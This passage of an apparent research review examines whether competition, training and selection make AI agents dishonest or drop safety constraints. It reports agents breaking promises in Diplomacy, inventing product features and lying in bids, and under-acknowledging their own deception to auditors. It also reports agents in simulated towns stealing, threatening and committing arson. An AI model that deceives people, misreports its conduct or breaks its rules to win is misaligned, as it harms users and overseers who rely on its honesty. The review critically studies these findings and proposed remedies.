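Zero-sum self-play can even strengthen a constraint if the players compete over safety. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, an attacker tries to draw harmful answers from a defender, and the defender's win rate on harmlessness settled near 100 percent. The defender won by observing its constraint, so it had no incentive to give it up.

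### Honesty in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a useful test of honesty because its seven players negotiate in private before moving simultaneously, and their agreements are not binding. The game is zero-sum overall, but *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that long-term trust can be critical to success.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) came close to testing constrained agents directly against unconstrained ones in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. They took agents trained to play without talking and let them agree on contracts about the next turn. With binding contracts, negotiators won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate. The researchers then introduced "deviators", which could agree to a contract and break it. Even simple deviators won almost three times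 as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

If an operator copied these agents in proportion to their wins, k would be nearly two-thirds. Agents that keep agreements would fall from 90 percent of the population to about half in two generations, if the deviators' advantage stayed the same as they spread.

When most agents punished anyone who broke a contract, simple deviators won less often than agents that kept every agreement. A deviator that optimised its behaviour against such a population broke agreements very rarely but still had a slight advantage. Punishing also put the agents that did it at a disadvantage, so Kramár and colleagues conclude that the population would not be completely stable if its members kept learning.

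Cicero, an agent built by Meta in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, negotiating in ordinary language. A planning module chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages based on the moves Cicero currently intended to make. To train the language model to do this, Bakhtin and colleagues inferred the intentions behind human players' messages, using a separate model trained only on exchanges that seemed truthful. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93 percent of Cicero's draft messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83 percent for a version that did not see the plan.

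The honesty constraint still allowed betrayal. Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could make a sincere offer and later attack the same player. It could also withhold information, since a filter discarded strategically poor messages. Being honest with a player about a planned attack would have helped that player defend against it.

Cicero's training did little to select against honesty. Its planner learned partly through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. Its language model learned to imitate human messages and was not rewarded for misleading other players to win. If designers had trained the language model directly on game results, its messages would have matched Cicero's plans only as long as that helped Cicero win.

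In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than once. A limited honesty constraint was therefore compatible with strong play. No results are available for an otherwise identical Cicero that was free to lie, so the constraint's effect on its performance is unknown.

Later researchers disagree that honesty is enough to master Diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) treats deception and betrayal as necessary, and looks for them by comparing the orders a player first intended, the messages it sent and the orders it finally gave. This comparison helps separate a lie from a change of mind. Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the agent learned to exploit features of the communication phase. An agent could do that without saying anything false, for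 example by choosing whom to talk to and when.

General-purpose language models also break promises in Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) ran eight games per model and found no clear relationship between a model's size and the share of promises it broke. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke the smallest share, and Kimi-K2, a smaller but more competitive model, broke the largest. The two models differ in too many other ways to tell whether breaking promises helped Kimi-K2 compete.

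### The missing experiment

Few published experiments set constrained learners against otherwise identical unconstrained ones, and the closest each lack an essential part of that comparison. Kramár and colleagues froze their agents' underlying policies and did not copy the winners. Wu and colleagues did not include rivals trained without a safety method. Self-play research on language models also lacks such a comparison when both sides compete over safety itself. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines an equilibrium for competing agents that each have their own constraints, but presents such settings mainly as future research.

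A direct test could begin with 30 copies of one trained agent, half of them with a rule against a profitable action. The game itself must not punish that action, or the rule would help its owner automatically. Researchers would then run four versions:

- With neither training nor copying, the difference in wins measures the rule's competitive cost.
- With training alone, any loss of the rule is due to learning.
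- With copying alone, any loss is due to replacement or chance.
- With both, the two routes can interact, as they do in population-based training.

The versions with copying would also need a neutral control. Researchers could repeat the test for each form of the rule (a fixed penalty, a hard limit and an inherited penalty), first in a zero-sum game and then in a game where agents can build reputations.

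The number of runs matters as much as the design. Suppose k is 0.05 and agents are copied but not trained. By the formula for small populations, unconstrained agents would take over in about 68 percent of runs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Researchers would need about 56 runs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Wu and colleagues trained each method five times.

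## Language models trained or revised to beat rivals

Cicero's designers never rewarded its language model for winning. El and Zou (2025) came closer to doing so in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained two small language models on an audience's choices between rival messages. Training changed each model's weights, and no model replaced another, so the experiment concerns learning rather than selection among models.

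The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. Their prompts called for persuasive text but included an instruction to stay faithful to the source, which is the safety constraint here. For each of 1,024 sources, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one.

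El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the draft that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same and also teaches the model to predict each audience member's comments. In both methods, the rival draft during training comes from the same model.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained original on 1,024 new sources. The table shows the percentage of contests the trained model won, so 50 means no improvement.

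| Model and training | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1 | 52.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3 | 54.2 | 52.8 |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9 | 54.9 | 52.4 |

GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The next table gives the percentage it flagged, with the change relative to the untrained model in brackets.

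| Harm | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) |
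| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen's 57.1 percent rise in misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches in 1,024. Its 188.6 percent rise in disinformation was larger, from about 17 posts to about 49. Llama's social-media disinformation fell under both training methods, even though both trained versions won more often than the original.

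In a rough calculation that treats messages as independent, only three changes are larger than two standard errors. Two are Qwen's increases in social-media disinformation, and the third is Llama's decrease under text feedback. El and Zou report standard deviations, but these come from repeating the GPT-4o check rather than the training, so they can't show which of the other changes are real.

The checks were also narrow. The disinformation check tested only whether a message contained numbers that were not in the source. It would catch a post that put a bombing's death toll at 80 when the article reported at least 78, but it would miss an invented claim without a number. The populism check looked for phrases such as "fight for the people", which a speech can use without contradicting the candidate's biography.

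El and Zou tested one of the trained models by showing people pairs of product descriptions and asking which would make them more likely to buy. In 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, people preferred the description from Llama trained with text feedback, close to its 55.9 percent in simulation. The choices came from 38 people judging 49 products, so they are not independent, and the reported p-value of 0.00016 is probably too small. The test supports the claim that the model became more persuasive, but it did not measure whether false statements persuaded people.

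### Whether the harm produces the wins

The "bargain" in the title is competitive success gained at the expense of alignment. For Llama's sales pitches, the measured increase in misrepresentation can explain only a small part of that success. Text feedback raised the win rate by 5.93 percentage points and the rate of misrepresentation by 0.32 points. Even if every additional misrepresentation had turned a certain loss into a certain win, together they would account for only 0.32 points of the gain. Most of it must have come from something else, such as style, or from exaggeration too mild for the check to flag. Additional disinformation could explain more of the gain for Qwen's social-media posts, up to 3.13 of 7.51 points.

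El and Zou also repeated the whole experiment with a second simulated audience, which they described by age, sex, education, income and location instead of by biography. Wins rose again, but the harms were less consistent:

| Harm | Average relative change, first audience | Average relative change, second audience |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
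| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |

Qwen's sales results are the hardest to explain as trading honesty for success. With the first audience, text feedback raised its win rate by half a point and misrepresentation by 39.6 percent. With the second, it raised the win rate by 7.75 points and misrepresentation by only 6.0 percent. El and Zou report strong positive correlations between performance and harm in 8 of 10 cases, but each correlation rests on at most three data points because there were only one untrained and two trained versions of each model.

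Some of the headline figures also combine results from different models. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populism, but the gain came from Llama trained with text feedback, while both increases in harm came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. The social-media figures all came from Qwen trained with text feedback.

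Harm may instead be a correlated trait, linked to something else that helps a model win. Or any further training may weaken behavior a model learned earlier, as it weakened refusals in the experiments by Liu, Fu and Ho. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by training another copy of each model on randomly chosen drafts, the equivalent of a neutral control, which El and Zou did not do.

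Training for commercial success does not always make models lie more. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests models on customer-service cases in which a company would profit by denying customers something they are owed, such as a refund. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the customer was owed, and scored only the cases it got right. Fine-tuning small open models to favour the company did not significantly increase lying, and fine-tuning them for honesty reduced it. Training based on grades for deception left models lying about as often when they had an incentive, but made their lies in a control condition more successful. The agents had no rivals, and the training experiments were so small that a modest effect could have gone undetected.

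### Bidders that revise their own instructions

An agent can also learn by editing its prompt, as in the bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues. The experiment's 50 scenarios gave bidders a reason to lie. In the published example, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other can build it in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. An honest bid from either would miss a requirement. The winner never has to deliver the work, so a successful lie has no later consequences.

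Bidders allowed to deceive won more after one revision, but so did bidders whose instructions did not mention deception. The table shows percentages for the second group.

| Model | Wins, before → after | Sessions with a false claim, before → after | Turns with a false claim, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8 → 44 | 88 → 94 | 52 → 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4 → 20 | 84 → 92 | 40 → 60 |
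| Kimi-K2 | 2 → 32 | 88 → 92 | 44 → 56 |
| GPT-5 | 6 → 48 | 94 → 98 | 64 → 78 |
| Grok-4 | 10 → 40 | 86 → 90 | 36 → 48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4 → 36 | 90 → 96 | 54 → 70 |

The large increases in wins may partly reflect a change of format. The "before" figures come from one-shot bids, in which the client usually hired neither bidder. For example, the two Qwen bidders won 8 and 4 percent of the time. In the longer debates, the client always hired one of the two, so bidders won half the time on average without any revision. The revision procedure uses five-round sessions, and if the "after" figures come from those, bidders could have won more often without learning anything.

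The last column also has a problem. A one-shot session has only one turn, so before revision the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of turns with one, but for Qwen the shares are 88 and 52 percent. The increase in the share of sessions is easier to interpret, but it is only two to four sessions out of 50.

Ying and colleagues also tried steering the revision, using three models and ten scenarios. In the neutral version, agents reflected freely on why they had won or lost. In the honesty-guided version, they were told not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. In the deception-guided version, they were encouraged to win at all costs.

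Bidders could still win after honesty guidance, and Gemini won every contest, but the guidance did not make them honest. Gemini and Kimi made false claims in fewer turns, yet each made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after neutral revision. The comparison with neutral revision is therefore between different patterns of lying. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra rhetoric that honesty requires, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

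Their evidence that deception transfers better to new situations has the same weakness. They took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tested them in nine others. Deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won all nine, while honesty-guided Qwen won 67 percent, equivalent to six. A difference of three scenarios is weak evidence for calling deception a general skill and honesty a fragile one.

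After neutral or honesty-guided revision, the agents acknowledged every instance of their own deception that the auditing model had found. After deception-guided revision, Gemini acknowledged 67 percent and Qwen 70 percent. Some agents described false statements as ordinary bargaining tactics. An operator who relies on agents to report their own lies could therefore miss more of them as the agents learn to deceive.

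In Ying and colleagues' experiment, one bidder revised its strategy once while its opponent stayed the same, and successful strategies did not spread to other agents. The experiment therefore does not test their claim that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which would mean that a population of deceivers could resist newcomers. The revision did not create the deception either, since every model already deceived in most sessions.

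A test of whether deception is stable could be fairly simple. If the client always hires one of two bidders, two equally matched deceivers each win half the time, so deception would resist honest newcomers if they won less than half of their contests against deceivers. Ying and colleagues had no truthful bidders to enter in such a contest. Honesty-guided Gemini won every contest against an unrevised opponent, but it was still lying, so its record is not evidence against stability.

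### Rivals without training

Both experiments changed the agents, so they cannot show how much dishonesty comes from the presence of rivals alone. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that compete without any training. Usually four agents each ran a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They started with $500, set their own prices, and could email, pay or supply one another. They were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged deception or collusion.

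Across 20 runs and 13 models, the researchers classified 12.6 percent of 2,583 emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained false factual claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. Two other judge models gave rates of 11.5 and 10.4 percent. Models can therefore behave this way without being optimised against rivals.

Many of these emails may have been mistakes. About 65 percent contained false factual claims, most of them about past payments or deliveries. Among the 131 such emails that had an available summary of the agent's reasoning, the main judge found none with an explicit intention to mislead. Excluding every email in the false-claim category lowers the rate to 4.4 percent. But the summaries can omit an agent's intentions, and agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments in their bank records. The judge also found knowing misrepresentation behind 69 emails that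 had looked acceptable.

Li and colleagues also ran 12 of the models without competitors. Average profit was $3,076 without competitors and $1,447 with them, and nine of the 12 models earned less when they competed. This comparison isolates the effect of competition on profit but not on honesty, because an agent running alone has no rivals to email.

In the competitive runs, the odds that an agent's next email to a counterparty would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high if any of the counterparty's last five emails had been misaligned. The ratio was still 1.42 when the researchers compared each agent only with itself. Low stock raised the odds by a factor of 1.58, although this result was weaker with the other two judges. Models that earned more when alone were no more likely to send misaligned emails.

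The odds of misalignment fell by about 10 percent every 30 days, or about three-quarters over the year. Bankruptcies removed some agents, but the decline also appeared within individual agents' emails. If these agents had been learning from experience to mislead their rivals, the odds should have risen.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of rivals on honesty. Language-model merchants wrote listings for products from real catalogues, and the researchers varied how many products were sold by several merchants at once. Merchants rarely invented product features when their products were distinctive, but did so much more when they competed directly. The models had not been trained to win sales, so this is evidence that they chose to invent features in response to competition. When merchants were told to be honest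 but also put under added pressure to win or match rivals, 63 to 80 percent of the features they added were false.

Honesty was also a serious disadvantage in this market, at least before buyers could complain. When language-model buyers compared an honest listing with a listing for the same product that added one invented feature, every model chose the false listing at least 80 percent of the time. If an operator copied merchants in proportion to those sales, k would be at least 0.75.

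Models differ greatly in how often they lie when given an incentive. In the customer-service cases, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 never lied when they had only a business incentive to do so, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases. If an experiment starts with a model that already lies this often, training may not make it much less honest.

### From learning to replacement

The three main designs change different things, and none of them copies successful agents:

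| Study | What changes | Whether agents are copied or removed |
|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | A model's weights, after training on the audience's choices | Neither |
| Ying and colleagues | One bidder's instructions, after a single revision | Neither |
| Li and colleagues | Conditions within a run, with no training | Bankrupt agents leave, but nobody copies the survivors |

Together, these studies support the claim that optimising for an audience can make some models less faithful to their sources. The effect depends on the model, the task and the audience. Agents can also be dishonest before this optimisation, so an experiment has to compare their behaviour before and after it to tell whether learning made them more dishonest.

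To see what replacement would add, suppose an operator started with a mix of El and Zou's models, 90 percent untrained and 10 percent trained with text feedback, and copied each in proportion to its wins. If the win rates stayed the same as the mix changed, the results would be as follows.

| | Llama, sales | Qwen, social media |
|---|---|---|
| Generations until 90 percent are trained | About 18 | About 15 |
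| Harmful messages at the start | 2.3% misrepresent the product | 2.0% contain disinformation |
| Harmful messages at the end | 2.6% | 4.5% |

In both cases, the trained model would quickly replace the original. Llama sellers would hardly become less honest, because the trained version misrepresents products only slightly more often than the original. The rate of disinformation among Qwen's posts would more than double. A trained model spreads faster the more it outperforms the original, but the harm it brings depends on what else the training changed.

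### Remedies

Telling agents to be honest did little in these settings. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the instruction, including an ethical appeal and a checklist. Under pressure to win, 43 to 93 percent of the features that merchants added were still false, compared with 82 to 99 percent without any honesty instruction. Only a warning about damage to the merchant's reputation helped substantially, and only with two of the four models.

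Developers can instead change what they reward. Fine-tuning for honesty worked in the customer-service cases, and *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning over several turns of conversation to the same problem. Such training needs a good measure of deception. In that work, a count of falsehoods correlated with human ratings at 0.61, while "belief misalignment", the gap between what a listener comes to believe and the truth, correlated at 0.79. A model that learns only to avoid falsehoods could still mislead by omission.

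Companies that offer training as a service can refuse some jobs. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, but it allowed them to train the model on the sales and social media tasks.

A marketplace usually cannot retrain its merchants or verify every claim, but it does receive complaints. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that uses only those complaints and the merchant's current reputation:

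P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here P is the loss of reputation, D is the complaint rate, r is current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the severity. The threshold τ protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. It was about 7.5 percent in the experiments, where 5 percent of satisfied buyers complained by mistake. Buyers scrutinise trusted merchants less, so λ makes each excess complaint count for more as reputation rises. With λ at 3.6, a merchant with a reputation of 1 loses 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with a reputation of 0.

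Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, but only 89 percent without the threshold. Merchants that invented features lost reputation and therefore sales, but this penalty alone barely changed what they wrote. They improved only when the researchers also gave them a note after each fall in reputation, which asked them to reconsider whatever might have caused it but did not mention honesty. A generic prompt to reflect, given at the same times, had almost no effect.

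When merchants had a memory of the note, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most features, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without that memory, merchants resumed lying once their reputation recovered. A marketplace can impose the penalty on every merchant, but it may be unable to add the note to agents that other companies run.

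A perfectly calculating merchant could also stay just below the threshold while misleading about 2 percent of buyers, or about 9 percent if only 30 percent of misled buyers complained. Language models that were told to exploit the threshold lied too much and lost their reputation. If operators copied merchants according to sales, the sales lost by less careful liars could help honest merchants spread, even if the liars never learned from the loss. However, Yang and colleagues did not copy or replace any merchants.

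## Populations of language-model agents: replacement and mixing

A marketplace can also become less honest by dropping weak merchants and copying successful ones, even if no merchant learns. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, only replacement and chance could change how agents behaved. The twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different prompts, and each round they answered an arithmetic question such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

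### A market that charges for tokens

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, while the other had no such fine but charged 1 unit per output token. When an agent went bankrupt, a program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude rewrote that survivor's prompt "with variation" to create a new agent. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, for 25 rounds each, and added ten neutral runs.

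The two markets were about equally harsh at first. An average agent answered 37 percent of questions correctly and used about 310 tokens per answer. It lost roughly 215 units a round in the market with fines and 210 in the market with token charges, so it would go bankrupt in the fifth round of either. To break even, it had to get 80 percent of answers right in the market with fines or keep its answers to 100 tokens in the market with token charges.

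| | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round | Founders with descendants at the end, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy may have risen in the neutral runs by chance, or because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. If rewriting caused the rise, it could also explain about half of the improvement in the market with fines. In the market with token charges, rewriting would have raised accuracy while selection lowered it, so the fall to 10 percent would understate the effect of selection. In the Price equation for that market, the copying term would be positive and the selection term negative. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection.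 They could not distinguish the fourth, the increase in token use in the market with fines, from the increase in the neutral runs.

Accuracy fell in the token market because it was correlated with token use. Claude ran with its separate reasoning mode switched off, so it had to multiply five-digit numbers in the same output that the market charged for. Across all 1,751 agents, average token use and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, so differences in length account statistically for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral runs, at 0.78, so selection did not create it. Many of these agents had closely related prompts, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. A calculator would probably have weakened the correlation, because agents could then have reached correct answers with fewer tokens.

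The agents could not have planned any of this. They had no memory, received no feedback, did not know the payment rules or that they could go bankrupt, and could not communicate with each other. The copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. Yet by the last rounds, prompts in the token market contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory", and those in the other market contained lines such as "Double-check your calculations". These lines came from blind rewrites that happened to be profitable, though someone reading them might assume that an engineer had written them to save money or prevent errors.

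### What carries over to safety constraints

Within 25 rounds, replacement removed something customers need, even though nobody rewarded its removal and no agent changed. The size of the effect on a safety constraint would depend on how strongly that constraint is linked to profit. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that models calculate better when they write out their steps. The link between honesty and profit could be much weaker, or positive.

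The effect of selection also depends on whether a constraint is in the model's weights or in its prompt. All twenty agents had the same weights, so selection could not act on anything Anthropic had trained into Claude. It could have acted on a rule that existed only in the prompts as easily as on an instruction to show working. Training may also limit what a new prompt can do. Claude will readily follow a prompt that tells it to be silent, but it might refuse one that tells it to cheat customers.

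Strong selection for brevity could also eliminate a safety rule that did not make agents less competitive. The family trees show that in eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral runs, although turnover was the same, at about two agents per round. Suppose half the founders had carried a rule against exaggeration that did not affect the length of their answers, and that rewriting always preserved the rule. In those eight runs, it would have either spread to every agent or disappeared, depending on which founder's descendants took over. Biologists call this hitchhiking. An operator could prevent the loss by giving the rule to every founder, as long as rewriting did not remove it later.

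Accuracy is also easier to check than most safety constraints. Anyone could have caught these agents' wrong answers with a calculator, and Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor performers to do badly in markets where customers verify the work. But a buyer who receives a working product may never find out that the seller skipped a safety check.

### When selection favours cooperation

In other experiments, selection has kept agents cooperative or made them more cooperative. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of twelve agents played a game in which, each round, half of them decided how much of their wealth to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect the same partner to repay it. But donors could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, and how the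 recipient's partner in that round had behaved earlier.

Vallinder and Hughes had groups of language-model agents play a game over ten generations, and ran the experiment five times per model. After 12 rounds in each generation, the poorer half of the group left, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Average wealth, the measure of cooperation, rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. All three models are now out of date, so the differences between them matter less than the fact that the same rules produced opposite trends.

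The outcome also seemed to depend on how generous a group was at first. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, agents in the first generation gave away 50, 53 and 54 percent of their wealth on average. In the two where it failed, they gave 44 and 47 percent. This looks like the tipping point in a game with two stable endpoints, but with only five runs, the two failures would be the two least generous groups one time in ten by chance.

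It is unclear how much of the rise was due to selection. In the best Claude run, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Cooperation may have risen partly because Claude tends to write a more generous strategy when asked to revise one. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and leave it to future work. A control with survivors chosen at random would have helped to settle it. The agents also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so unlike the arithmetic agents, they could plan for selection.

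Newer models still differ widely. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The model's developer was the strongest predictor of the outcome. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, aggressive strategies won in up to 77 percent of the runs that began with a biased population. With GPT-5.4 Mini, cooperative strategies won in 70 percent of runs under one style of prompting.

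Selection also favoured cooperation when the rules of the game supported it. In simulated selection by Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-4o and Qwen-30B occasionally defected even when the games included mechanisms such as contracts. As their share of the population fell, cooperative outcomes rose to 90–100 percent.

### A rule against harm

Most of these agents cooperated because it paid, and none had a firm rule to do so. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, came closer to testing a constraint. They simulated hunter-gatherers with GPT-5-mini, starting each run with two agents of each of four moral types:

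- Universal agents care about everyone and never rob or fight, even in retaliation.
- Reciprocal agents help those who would help them in return.
- Kin-focused agents look after their relatives and may rob or kill anyone else.
- Selfish agents care only about their own survival and reproduction.

Agents gathered plants, hunted, shared food, talked and had children, who always inherited their parent's type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at the end.

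| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Universal agents, the only type with a rule against harm, survived most often overall. Zhou and colleagues suggest they did well when types were hidden because no other agent could mistake them for a threat. But that setting had only four runs, and universal agents could easily have survived in all four by luck.

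The selfish type's poor record doesn't clearly show that robbing and fighting hurt survival, because selfish agents may have died out from neglecting their young. They were instructed to have as many children as possible and give them no help. Newborns started with 3 health points out of a maximum of 40, and since the simulation outlasted any individual, a type could survive only through its children. Even so, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal agents when food was plentiful.

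Kin-focused agents make a better comparison, because they could also harm outsiders but raised their children. In the easiest setting, with plentiful food and visible types, they survived in 6 of 8 runs, while universal agents, which had a rule against harm, survived in 4. Kin-focused agents also dominated most runs when Zhou and colleagues repeated this setting with two other models. Universal agents helped everyone early on, and kin-focused agents took that help while spending their own surplus on their families. In the other three settings, universal agents survived in 8 of 12 runs and kin-focused agents in 2, so which type did better depended on the environment.

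Each type had only two founders, so a few failed hunts could end a lineage. Zhou and colleagues had no neutral control, but all the types were in the same runs, so comparing them at least partly accounts for luck. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule against harm, because universal agents were also more generous and more forgiving than the others, and either trait could have helped or hurt them. A cleaner test would compare reciprocal agents with and without the rule.

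### A greedy newcomer

Rivals can also affect a constrained agent without replacing it. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied groups of agents that shared a resource, such as a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to that limit, so five agents could each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock fell below 5 tons, it was gone for good. The agents talked after each harvest.

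In one experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a sustainable harvest before a fifth joined. The newcomer had not seen their earlier discussions and was told to maximise its own profit without regard for the others. Across three versions of the game, the resource lasted the full year in 5 of 15 runs with the newcomer and 8 of 15 without it. A difference of three runs could easily be due to chance, but the average agent's total harvest also fell by nearly half, from 66.0 to 34.8, and the harvest was shared much less equally.

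The figures don't show whether the original agents became greedier. The share of harvests that were too large rose from 10.8 to 15.7 percent, but the newcomer alone could have caused that increase. In one run that Piatti and colleagues describe, the original agents influenced the newcomer, which took a large catch in its first month and then reduced its harvests after the others talked to it. GPT-4o was the best of the models they tested in 2024, and stronger models may be better at persuading a newcomer, or at resisting persuasion.

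### Simulated towns

The company Emergence AI made the best-known claim that agents lose their restraint among less restrained rivals. It ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents in the same ten roles. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents needed energy to stay alive and credits to buy it. They could talk, publish, pass laws and vote. They could also punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings, although their instructions described all three as crimes.

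*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's first report on the project, says that Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. The report raises the possibility that agents which are safe on their own pick up bad habits from those around them when they have to compete or stay alive, but states that it makes no causal claims about the models.

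The later paper gives the numbers behind this. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, compare how often each model's agents broke the rules in the two kinds of town:

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town | Agents in mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 | 3 |
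| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3 |

The Claude figure comes from three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade, during a single dispute. Flora, an agent running on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. On day ten, Kade threatened Flora and then stole its credits twice. The agent in the same role in the Claude-only town took 1,826 actions without a violation. But an agent that broke rules at Kade's rate in the mixed town would still have about a one-in-four chance of committing no violations in that many actions.

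Kade's behaviour looks more like choice than learning. It had a persistent memory and could have made retaliation a habit, but it committed no further violations, even though Flora set fire to twelve more buildings on day twelve. A stronger test would move Kade, with its memory intact, back into a town of Claude agents.

The largest change was in the opposite direction. At the rate in the all-Grok town, the Grok agents in the mixed town would have committed about 105 violations, but they committed 10. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the restraint of the agents around them. Retaliation could also explain it, because victims in the all-Grok town often hit back at once, and these exchanges escalated into threats and theft. Roles may have contributed too. The rate for a single-model town averages over ten roles, while the rate for Grok in the mixed town covers only three. Those three did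 not include the "conflict mediator", who was instructed to provoke conflict, by physical confrontation if necessary.

Even agents that shared a model behaved differently. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, and the third committed 3. In its first report, Emergence AI gave a higher total of 352 crimes for this town and said the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the population may have developed some restraint, but the deaths are a simpler explanation.

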